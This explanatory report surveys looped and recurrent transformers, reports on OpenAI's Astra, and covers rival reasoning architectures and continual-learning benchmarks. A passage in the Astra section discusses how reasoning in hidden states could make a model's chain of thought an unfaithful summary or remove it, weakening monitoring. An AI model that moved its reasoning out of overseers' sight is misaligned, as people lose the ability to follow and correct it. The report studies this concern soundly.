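In comparisons at equal computation, looping seems to help modestly. Raschka reports on SMELT, a September 2026 study in which researchers ran the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model's layers twice. They made the layers narrower to offset the computation added by the second pass, and added experts to restore the number of weights, so the looped and ordinary models had about the same computation, weights and cache. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design in which a router gives each token one, two or three passes, the smallest looped models did worse than ordinary ones, while the larger ones matched or slightly outperformed their ordinary counterparts.

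Looped models do better in comparisons at an equal number of weights. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes a small model that reuses eight blocks for a total of 20 block applications. It predicts text better than a model that uses eight blocks once each, with a loss of 2.680 against 2.738, but does two and a half times as much work in those blocks. This result is relevant to developers who are short of memory, for instance on a phone, while SMELT is more relevant to those short of processors.

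Later models use only a few loops. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 blocks four times, for 192 block applications. It has a learned gate for stopping early, but Raschka found that its published software computes all four passes anyway. Loopie, from July 2026, has 20 billion weights, uses 2 billion of them for each token and makes two passes. The two-pass figure comes from an AI-written research summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, and the essayist had mostly not checked that summary. Nanbeige's developers also chose two passes, because more brought only marginal improvement, slowed training considerably and made it less stable.

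Applying the same function many times can make a model unstable. If each pass enlarges a small disturbance by 10%, 32 passes enlarge it 21-fold, and the signals that adjust the weights in training can grow in the same way. If each pass shrinks it by 10%, only about 3% remains after 32 passes. Separate layers can compensate for one another, but a looped block has to limit this growth and shrinkage at every repetition.

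Several groups worked on this instability in 2026. According to the AI-written summary, Fu and colleagues found that simple looped transformers got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version could be trained with 12. *LoopMTP* (2026) reports that LoopFormer, which it describes as the best earlier looped model, was so unstable that the experimenters had to try 12 combinations of training settings for every number of loops. Geiping and colleagues kept their loop stable partly by supplying the original input on each pass and using extra normalisation. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) compares several ways of feeding the input back in.

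Looping a model that wasn't trained for it is even harder, but it can work. An ordinary block adds a correction to the hidden state, x + f(x), and running it again applies roughly the same correction twice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* that this usually makes a finished model worse. They replaced the single large correction with several smaller ones, which raised a small Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 2.6 percentage points. The model's weights didn't change, so one could reasonably call this an inference-time procedure and not an architecture.

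In these experiments, looping helps with multi-step problems more than its effect on text prediction would suggest, so it does more than save memory. Most of that help seems to come from depth, though, which separate layers also provide. Nobody has shown that dozens of loops are the best use of computation in a large model, and the trend in published models is towards a handful.

### What did OpenAI change in Astra?

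On 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, and that it had improved the model's performance. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article likened the technique to that of Geiping and colleagues.

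OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the computation graph for its current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here presumably means the longest chain of operations in one forward pass. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could have up to 200 in sequence, which might be 50 blocks used four times, 100 blocks used twice or 200 separate blocks with no loop. Pachocki's statement is consistent with all three designs.

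Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which comes closer to confirming the story. Pachocki promised more details about the architecture. Where he discusses the origins of reasoning models in his essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he credits training. He recalls results from mid-2023 that convinced OpenAI it could scale up a method for getting pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reasoning without written steps improves with some architectural changes and with better text prediction, which any model can get from more or better pretraining. The study's summary doesn't identify the architectural changes.

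Looping is unlikely to be the main cause of Astra's gains. Pachocki's depth limit applies to all of OpenAI's leading models at the time, presumably including Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two can't differ enormously in depth. Written reasoning also adds far more serial work than a few loops do. A second pass only doubles the number of layers that a chain of thought runs through in sequence, and writing twice as much would do the same.

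The published experiments also point to a moderate effect. SMELT reduced training computation by less than a fifth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes an estimate that running a block twice is equivalent to having about 1.38 times as many weights. Raschka credits Astra's performance mainly to training and data, citing reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers so that models could practise using software during reinforcement learning, and a remark by NVIDIA's chief executive that OpenAI was training Astra on about 100,000 of NVIDIA's newest processors.

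At a given level of accuracy, Astra writes fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be because looping lets it do more of its thinking inside each pass, or because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes that it then has to correct. Token use also varies with model size within the GPT-5.6 family, where the smaller Luna writes 80% more tokens than Sol for about the same performance.

Depth could matter more than this for what a model can do without writing anything. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers would double the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with no chain of thought. Twice as many layers would then multiply that length by about six. The essay's author, who worked on the estimate, isn't very confident in it and expects loops to help less than separate layers. OpenAI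 would have to train Astra with and without looping and publish the results to settle how much it contributed.

### An old modification or a first step?

Raschka calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak", which is hard to dispute for a model with two or four fixed passes. The idea dates from 2018 and reuses ordinary layers, so unrolling the loop gives an ordinary transformer. The model still writes its reasoning in tokens, and reusing a layer hides no more of that reasoning than adding one would. Such a loop is a modification of the 2017 design, so if Astra has one, its achievements are still those of a transformer.

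The other reading is based on where the modification could lead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low. Adding layers to an ordinary transformer means training a new one, whereas the model of Geiping and colleagues can run more loops without retraining. Developers could save compute by training a model with a few loops, then use many when it answers questions. At some point most of the deliberation would take place in hidden states, and the chain of thought would become a summary of it or disappear. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this worries people because hidden reasoning is much harder to follow than written steps.

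Results so far are mixed on how much adding more loops helps. Geiping and colleagues found that accuracy always levelled off as they added loops, though harder tasks took more loops to reach that point. According to the AI-written summary, the models of Fu and colleagues performed unpredictably when run for more loops than in training. The essay's guess is that Astra makes three or four passes. It expresses less worry about a race to hundreds of loops because the deepest designs haven't clearly been the best.

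Another argument for expecting more recurrence is that reinforcement learning requires the model to write its own attempts one token at a time, which removes much of the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks from training in parallel. The more training compute a developer spends on reinforcement learning, the less it loses by choosing a recurrent design.

Suppose recurrence makes pretraining take ten times as long and leaves reinforcement learning unaffected. If pretraining takes up 99% of the original training time, total training takes 9.9 times as long. If pretraining takes up half, total training takes 5.5 times as long, and at 10% it takes only 1.9 times as long. A developer might avoid even that increase by pretraining an ordinary transformer and adding the recurrence afterwards, roughly as Coconut does.

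The argument is sound, but it applies more to recurrence from token to token, as in Coconut, than to looping. A looped transformer can still process a whole text in parallel, so recurrence slows its training less. The argument also assumes that reinforcement learning is unaffected, which is too optimistic. Once an ordinary transformer has written an attempt, the computer can calculate the weight changes for all the tokens together, but for a recurrent model it has to go back through them in order. Adding recurrence late also may not work well. Nanbeige's developers found that looping a model from the start of pretraining gave significantly better results than converting a finished one.

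Passing hidden states from token to token would be a larger departure from the transformer than anything reported about Astra. Each token would lengthen the chain of computation, even if the model wrote no words, and part of the training could no longer run in parallel. A model that reasoned mainly this way would have a different core design, even if every layer still contained attention.

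## Do rival architectures reason better?

In a debate in May 2026, Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, said that any design meant to replace the transformer should have a better scaling curve. This means that its errors should fall faster as developers add computation, even if it starts out worse.

Suppose a transformer's error after C units of training computation is C^−0.05, and a rival's is 1.2 × C^−0.0675. At C = 1 the rival is 20% worse. It catches up when C^0.0175 = 1.2, which takes about 33,000 units. With an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.0675, it would need about 83 million. A lab could easily abandon the better design after a few small experiments. A good result at one small size is also weak evidence of how a design will do at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's own lead over the older LSTM grew with computation.

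Llion Jones, another author of the 2017 paper, replied that the transformer is a local optimum, meaning that small changes tend to make it worse but a very different design may be better. Adrian Kosowski of Pathway argued for reasoning in hidden states instead of text. Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI expected different designs to suit different uses. Both companies develop alternatives to the standard transformer, so Kosowski and Lechner have a commercial interest in the answer. Lechner's position also partly avoids the question of whether rival architectures reason better, because a design could be worth having on a phone without reasoning better than a large transformer.

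Existing hardware favors the transformer, which complicates any comparison with rival architectures. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large matrices, which suits the transformer's parallel training, whereas a traditional recurrent network leaves much of the processor idle. If a processor ran a transformer at 40% of its top speed and a rival at 4%, the rival would have to learn ten times as much from each operation to match the transformer in the same processor time. A good design may therefore perform poorly because it doesn't suit the hardware, though this doesn't show that any particular rival is good.

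### What a recurrent state adds in theory

Kosowski's argument depends on what a hidden state can do. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that Mamba and related state-space models can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. They therefore face the same obstacle with the five-cup puzzle as a transformer does, even though Mamba carries a running summary from token to token, which seems well suited to the puzzle.

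Mamba's update multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor and then adds a term computed from the input, so it can shrink a number but can't swap two of them. A traditional recurrent network mixes all the numbers at every step, so a single layer can track the cups as they are swapped.

Later work found a cheap remedy. Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention in Qwen's models, multiplies its old table by I − βkkᵀ, leaving aside the gate. Suppose the table holds two items and k = (1, −1)/√2. The multiplier then depends on β as follows:

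β = 1: [½ ½; ½ ½], which replaces both items with their average

β = 2: [0 1; 1 0], which swaps them

In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024), Grazzi, Siems and colleagues showed that allowing β to go up to 2 lets such models track states they otherwise can't, such as whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. DeltaProduct (2025) applies several of these updates per token, so it can carry out more complex rearrangements in one step.

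A computer can still merge these updates because they are matrix multiplications. A traditional recurrent network can handle longer chains of dependent steps because its updates are nonlinear, but this nonlinearity also means a computer generally can't merge them.

Unlike a chain of thought, a recurrent state doesn't require the model to write anything, which could help it keep track of variables in a long program. The drawback is the weaker recall that Allen-Zhu measured in linear models.

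### Small networks that refine their answers

The best-known rival of 2025 was built for puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence with two modules that work at different speeds. Given a puzzle x, the modules update their states z like this:

fast module, at every step: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

slow module, after every T steps: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

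The fast module works on details until its state settles. The slow module then updates its own state, which gives the fast module a new problem. After several cycles, the model reads an answer from the slow state. It can repeat this process up to 16 times, starting each round from the states where the previous one ended. During training, a learned signal determines when to stop.

The model, HRM for short, has 27 million weights and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, without any training on text. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the older set of grid puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Wang and colleagues report that leading language models scored zero on their very hard Sudokus and 30 × 30 mazes. The version of HRM trained on 1,000 Sudokus scored 55%, although they call HRM's Sudoku performance nearly perfect.

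The comparison with language models is uneven, because HRM trained on these kinds of puzzle. A fairer comparison is with a network of the same size that learned to give the answer directly. That network scored zero on the Sudokus and mazes and 21% on ARC-AGI-1, so something about HRM clearly helped.

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports what happened when ARC Prize replaced or removed one part of HRM at a time to find out what drove its performance. HRM first scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the training unchanged. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although HRM used more computation.

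The repeated rounds of refinement mattered far more. Adding one round raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one in testing scored over 15 points more than a model trained with only one.

HRM's score also depended on training with the worked examples that come with each test puzzle. This was within the rules because the answers stayed hidden, but it differs from reading the examples and working out the rule. When HRM answers, it receives only a grid and an identification number for the puzzle. It has to learn during training which rule goes with which number, so it can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. When ARC Prize trained it on only the test puzzles' examples, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set.

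Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the hierarchy altogether. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has a single network f with two layers, which works on the question x, the current answer y and a scratch state z:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

It goes through this sequence three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. With only 7 million weights, it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper won the top paper prize in ARC Prize 2025. The version with attention solved 85% of the mazes and 75% of the Sudokus, while the version without attention solved 87% of the Sudokus but none of the mazes. This fits Lechner's view that different uses call for different designs.

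TRM did worse when it was larger. Going from two layers to four, with fewer repetitions to keep the computation about equal, lowered its Sudoku score from 87% to 80%. Adding more repetitions also stopped helping. This is the opposite of what Kaiser asked for, though the cause may be the small training set, since a larger network can more easily memorise 1,000 Sudokus. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects this is why small recursive networks beat bigger ones, but has no theory to explain it.

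*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM also needs the puzzle number and scores zero if that number is blank or random. Voting over 1,000 samples added almost 11 points, and the model reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step. On ARC puzzles, then, long deliberation at answer time contributes less than TRM's design suggests.

Repetition can still help on other problems. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five designs on grid puzzles over 16 steps. HRM and the looped transformers steadily corrected their answers, while an ordinary transformer and an older recurrent network kept getting more than 30 cells wrong. Since the looped transformers improved too, this kind of correction doesn't require HRM's two-speed hierarchy. HRM's modules are four-layer transformers, so HRM is closer to a transformer with nested loops than to a replacement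 for the transformer.

### From puzzles to language

Sapient has since applied its design to text. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a billion weights on 40 billion distinct tokens for about $1,500. The model solved 84.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 56.2% of the competition problems in MATH. The company says the model is competitive with open models two to seven times its size that used 96 to 432 times as much training computation.

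But HRM-Text and those models also learned in different ways. Instead of predicting every token of ordinary text, HRM-Text trained only on pairs of instructions and responses, and only its predictions of the responses counted. It could also read each instruction in both directions. The team tested the same changes on an ordinary transformer with a billion weights and matched the training computation:

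| Training | Transformer, GSM8K | HRM, GSM8K | Transformer, MATH | HRM, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict all tokens | 48.4% | 66.2% | 35.4% | 44.3% |
| Predict responses only | 69.8% | 79.9% | 47.0% | 54.2% |
| Also read instructions in both directions | 75.1% | 84.5% | 48.4% | 56.2% |

With the best training, the architecture added nine points on GSM8K and eight on MATH. The training changes alone raised the transformer's scores by 27 and 13 points. Most of the apparent advantage over other small models may therefore come from the training, but the architecture also helped, and it did so on open-ended text rather than a single kind of puzzle.

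Sapient also compared HRM with looped transformers and other repeating designs. The repeating designs beat ordinary transformers of the same size, though less consistently against larger ones given equal training computation, which suggests that repetition again explains part of the gain. HRM did better than the other repeating designs. However, Sapient was testing its own design, and the models had at most a billion weights, so the results don't show whether HRM's lead would grow, shrink or disappear in a large model.

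### The Dragon Hatchling

Pathway's Dragon Hatchling, introduced in 2025 by Kosowski and colleagues, departs further from the transformer. It combines linear attention with a very large set of artificial neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. Its designers borrowed ideas from the brain, such as sparse activity and lasting connections between neurons. In the original tests, versions with 10 million to a billion weights roughly matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 transformer, when both had the same size and training data.

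Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, present a version for reasoning. It reads a puzzle's worked examples D one at a time and stores what it learns in a memory S. It then refines a hidden workspace H before giving an answer:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ), then Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

The weights don't change during this process. Unlike HRM and TRM, BDH-CQ can therefore attempt a puzzle it has never trained on, which is what Chollet designed the test to measure.

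| Model | Weights | Public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved | Trained on the test puzzles' examples? | Reported cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | Yes | $1.48 |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | Yes | $1.76 |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | No | $0.0007 |

BDH-CQ scored 29.5% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each. This may overstate its ability, since HRM scored about nine points lower on the hidden puzzles than on the public ones. BDH-CQ also trained on a large collection of similar puzzles, so like HRM it is a specialist, though a more flexible one.

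Pathway's main claim is that its model costs less to run. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose language model, scored 34.2% at its low setting for about $0.008 a puzzle, 11 times as much as Pathway's model. But elsewhere in their paper, Engdahl and colleagues also give $0.0027 for the same score, which would reduce the ratio to about three. The leading models Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 97–98% for $0.50 to $0.60 a puzzle, according to TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT*.

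The experiments on BDH-CQ's failures are more informative about its reasoning. In one, the model had to sort coloured bars by height after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was almost always right with five bars, but got only 8 of 24 right with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding one example with eight bars raised its score on a set of eight-bar puzzles from 0 to 13 out of 24. The model evidently learned something about sorting, but not a procedure that works for any number of bars.

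In another experiment, it could rotate a pattern and move it to a marked place without a mistake, but it never managed to swap two colours and move the pattern. On ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles, it often solved some of a puzzle's three test grids but not all of them, which suggests that it hadn't fully learned the rule.

Pathway reports that larger versions, from one billion to 600 billion weights, follow "Transformer-like scaling laws", but has not published the curves. Even if true, this wouldn't pass Kaiser's test, which requires a better curve than the transformer's. Kaiser, whom Pathway has named among its backers, nevertheless praised the result in TechRadar as evidence that architecture can drive progress in reasoning. Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret, so outsiders can't work out which state-tracking problems the model could solve. Two of the paper's co-authors from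 outside the company carried out the audit that reproduced the model's score.

### Designs with a claim to a better curve

The most direct attempt to pass a test like Kaiser's came from Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025). An ordinary transformer goes straight from a text x to a prediction y. An energy-based transformer instead gives every pair of text and prediction a score E(x, y), the energy, which is low when the two fit together. It starts with a random prediction and improves it step by step:

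yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ − α ∇E(x, yᵢ)

The gradient ∇E is the direction of change in the prediction that raises the energy fastest, so the model moves the prediction in the opposite direction by an amount set by α. It can take more steps on a difficult prediction and compare several predictions by their energies. The energies give the network a built-in way to check its own answers, an ability people associate with System 2.

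Gladstone and colleagues found that the design improved up to 35% faster than a standard modern transformer as they added data, weights or computation. Extra thinking improved its results on language tasks by 29% more than it improved the transformer's. These are the right measurements for Kaiser's test. But the largest models had 800 million weights, and the language tests mostly measured how well the models predicted text, not how many problems they solved. Each training step takes more computation, because the model has to learn through its own series of corrections. An advantage of this size would be very valuable if it held at the scale of leading models, but small experiments can't establish that. The network that computes the energy is still a transformer.

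Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S2-Mobius keeps attention too, but changes where the model stores knowledge. In an ordinary transformer, each layer's feedforward network stores its own facts. If the model doesn't retrieve a fact when it passes through the layer that holds it, it has to generate another token before it can use that layer again. Mobius puts this knowledge in a shared pool that every layer can use.

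According to 机器之心's *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (2026), a Chinese article that strongly favours the design, a Mobius model with 7 billion weights matched a transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 60% of the data. A 35-billion-weight version ran almost four times as efficiently as a transformer without losing accuracy. The data saving is useful, but a result at one size doesn't show that Mobius improves faster than a transformer with scale. If the saving were the same at every size, Mobius's lead would stay constant.

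### Planning with predicted states

LeCun's current work follows the plan he set out in 2022, in which a machine chooses actions by predicting their consequences. The plan's central component is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns part of a video into vectors, and another predicts the vectors for a missing part. The model doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. Training has to prevent the model from giving every video the same vector, because its predictions would then be perfect but contain no information about the video.

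The clearest test of this approach for planning is Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025. Meta first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used 62 hours of robot video to teach it to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicted the results of different movements, carried out the first step of the best plan and planned again. The arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65% to 80% of attempts.

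V-JEPA 2 plans towards a goal that it receives only when it is running, as LeCun wanted. But the tasks were short and didn't resemble writing a mathematical proof or a large program. V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformers, so it mainly changes what the network learns to predict. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models. The company doesn't appear to have published a result that can be used to compare its models with language models on reasoning.

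Other researchers have put a small planner inside a language model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test-Time Memory*, describe a layer that treats the next few tokens as a control problem. Starting from a hidden state h₀, it looks for the series of actions u₁, u₂, … with the lowest total cost:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ, cost = Σₜ (hₜᵀQₜhₜ + uₜᵀRₜuₜ)

The model works out the matrices from the context and uses only the first action to choose its next token. Because each predicted state depends linearly on the previous one, the computer can find the best plan quickly. Adding such layers to existing language models reportedly improved results by up to 27.8% on a set of 500 competition problems. On harder competitions, the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts doubled or tripled.

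If the gains hold in larger models, they would support LeCun's view that a built-in planner helps, but not the view that the transformer must be replaced. The layer is added to a pretrained transformer, so the result is an extended transformer under this report's definitions.

### Jerry Tworek's case against the transformer

Some of the strongest criticism now comes from people who built the leading models. Jerry Tworek, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, helped develop its o1 and o3 reasoning models. He has since founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, a former co-lead of pretraining for Google's Gemini. Both explain why they want a new architecture in an interview reported in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (August 2026, in Chinese).

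Tworek used to think large-scale reinforcement learning was the last step needed for human-level AI, which in 2024 he expected to arrive in 2025. But he saw models improve quickly on hard reasoning tests without becoming as reliable in everyday use. Researchers designed training tasks for the abilities they wanted, then tested the models on similar tasks. When a model failed at something new, it didn't learn on its own, so people had to collect examples and train it again. Tworek wants an architecture that has learned how to learn and can keep changing as people use it, without losing its old abilities.

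Anil complains that transformers have too little serial depth. He regards chains of thought as a patch for having too few layers, one that makes answers slow and expensive. He also accepts a strict version of the hardware argument, which holds that a design has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real machines, however good it is in theory.

许's *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化* summarises another interview, in which Tworek still calls large-scale reinforcement learning necessary for human-level AI. He blames the transformer's long dominance on the difficulty of testing alternatives. A researcher had to write difficult code for each new design and then win approval for enough computing power to try it at scale. Coding agents now make writing the code much easier, and Core Automation plans to use them to revisit designs that earlier researchers abandoned.

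This may be the best reason to expect more serious rivals soon, but Core Automation doesn't appear to have released a model or a test result. Tworek's experience makes his diagnosis worth taking seriously, although he also has a company to promote. His main objection is that transformers don't keep what they learn from a problem, not that they fail to reason about it. A network that deliberates better in its hidden state could have the same fault.

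## Which parts of human deliberation are still missing?

Tworek objects to the strong form of the claim, which is that small changes to the transformer are enough for everything human deliberation requires. Critics in 2025 and 2026 often said that language models lack lasting learning from experience. They also said the models lack memory beyond the context window and the ability to learn from few examples, plan over weeks, and notice that a line of thought has failed.

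### Learning that lasts

A formula in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) separates the places where an AI system can keep what it learns:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

A person's brain changes all the time, but a deployed language model normally keeps the same weights. New experience can change only what the software around the model stores, such as notes, unless the developer trains the model again. That training can overwrite older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989.

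More than 50 professionals helped write the exam's 120 tasks. Each task has five assignments from one job, and later assignments draw on earlier ones. In one task, the agent compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, patches it, checks the security of the result and writes a notice for customers. The agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, 27 on average, to reach the next assignment. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

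Much of this may be ordinary unreliability. An agent that got each item right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would pass an assignment 58% of the time and five in a row only 7% of the time, however well it remembered earlier work. Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments and between 66% and 85% of the later ones it reached, with no steady decline. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that measuring the value of knowledge carried from task to task would require a comparison with agents whose stored knowledge is reset between tasks.

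Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, made a comparison of this kind. They ran each system through a series of related problems, then ran it on the same problems with no memory of the others. Their measure is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has gained 15 of the 60 points available, so its gain is 25%. In one test, a system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. If it learns these quirks, it needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the tables change, so it also has to discard some of what it learned.

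| How the system remembers | Model | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| Condenses older history (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% |
| Keeps a notes file | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
| Keeps the whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| Retrieves stored memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Keeps a notes file | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% |

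No special memory system clearly beat keeping everything in the context, though the margins of error are several points wide. This partly favors the transformer, because developers have already been lengthening the context. But even the best system achieved only a quarter of the available gain, and a context eventually fills up. The small loss from condensing the history suggests that a full context may do little harm, at least over the few dozen problems in each series. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that updates its weights, so their results can't show whether one would do better.

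Results were less encouraging on a card game called Earthborne Rangers. People take two to four hours to play the part that Epoch AI uses, and may need dozens of games to master it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played it 30 times. They had the rulebook and were encouraged to take notes, but their scores didn't improve and stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21. Newer models have played the game since, but by September 2026 Epoch AI had stopped publishing charts of how scores change with practice.

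Part of the trouble may be that models write poor notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large succeeded at 6.4% of tasks with no memory, 10.3% with a store of its experience and 17.0% with a store of instructions. With a store built by a Sonnet model, it succeeded at 28.9%, though its weights hadn't changed. Some of that last gain may come from reusing Sonnet's solutions, but the result suggests that a frozen transformer can use much better notes than it writes. Developers could train models to write better notes.

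### Learning from a few examples

A person can often pick up a new concept from one good explanation. Whether a transformer can do so depends on whether it is learning during training or from examples in its prompt. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would need roughly 170,000 years to read that much text. But once trained, GPT-6.2 Astra solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from a few examples each.

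The first comparison exaggerates the gap, since the model learns far more facts than any person and starts without whatever evolution has built into the brain. The second may understate it, because developers can train models on similar puzzles. Still, models can clearly learn quickly from what is in the context, but they have no efficient way to move that knowledge into their weights.

Developers can work around this by putting the examples back in the context each time, or by generating many practice problems from a few examples and training the model on them. A capable enough model might prepare the problems and run the training itself. In 2019, Bengio proposed building better assumptions into the network so that it would need fewer examples.

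### Long plans and failed attempts

People carry out months-long projects by dividing them into stages and revising the plan as they go. METR, an evaluation group, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models complete half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Longer tests are expensive to run and hard to validate, which is one reason Asawa and colleagues kept theirs short.

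For longer projects, a harness can keep the plan in a file and divide the work among many agents, each with its own context. LeCun would instead build the planning into the network, but researchers have tested his approach on short robot tasks, which don't show whether it would help with a project that takes weeks.

Reasoning models such as R1-Zero detect many of their own mistakes, but they are less good at dropping an assumption they made several problems earlier. In the database test, Asawa and colleagues often saw systems stick to early, incorrect assumptions about the data even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

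The first assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* give a rough measure of recovery from failure. Opus 5 failed 25 of the 120 with a single attempt. In a separate run, the graders told it which category of requirements it had missed and let it try again, and it failed 17. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures fell from 50 to 42. With a hint about the location of the error, Opus 5 recovered from perhaps a third of its failures and Sol from perhaps a sixth. Nobody gave the same assignments to people under the same conditions, and a professional might also miss one item in 27.

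The usual workaround is to have something else check the model's work, such as software tests, the proof checker Lean or a second agent. Energy-based transformers, which score their own predictions, would build some of the checking into the network.

### Titans and Nested Learning

The most developed proposals for lasting memory come from Google. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a language model an extra memory, M, which is itself a small neural network. Its weights keep changing as the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, much as attention does, and M has to learn to return v when given k. Its error is ℓ = |M(k) − v|², and the gradient ∇ℓ measures how surprising the token is. The memory changes according to

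Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − γ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The step size γ controls how strongly a surprise changes M. The carry-over η makes the effect of a surprise last for a while, so that M also stores what comes just after a surprising event. The forgetting rate α controls how quickly M loses old material. The network sets all three according to the text it is processing.

Suppose M is a single number, currently 3, and the new value is 5. The gradient is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. With γ = 0.25 and no forgetting, S is 1 and the memory moves to 4. If the new value had been 3, there would have been no surprise and nothing to store. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen's models also correct their memory by the size of the error, but they store everything in a table, while M can have several layers, which lets it represent more complicated relationships.

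There are three ways to attach the memory, M, to attention, and all of them extend the transformer. In the first, the model reads a long text in segments, looks up relevant material in M and places it next to the current segment, so that attention can use both. In the second, a gate combines M's output with that of attention over a short window. In the third, M is a layer that processes the text before attention does.

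Behrouz and colleagues trained Titans models with 170 million to 760 million weights. The models did better than transformers with the same context window and could find information in texts of more than two million tokens. Behrouz and colleagues also proved that Titans can solve problems outside TC0, the class of problems an ordinary transformer is limited to in one pass.

In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Google's Titans design on a small scale because Google hadn't published its code. On a test of predicting which film a user would watch next, adding the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, though an older transformer scored 0.45. But when they froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new articles, performance hardly changed over 50 rounds and then slowly got worse. They suspect that the frozen layers kept producing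 keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. If so, lasting learning may require changes throughout the network.

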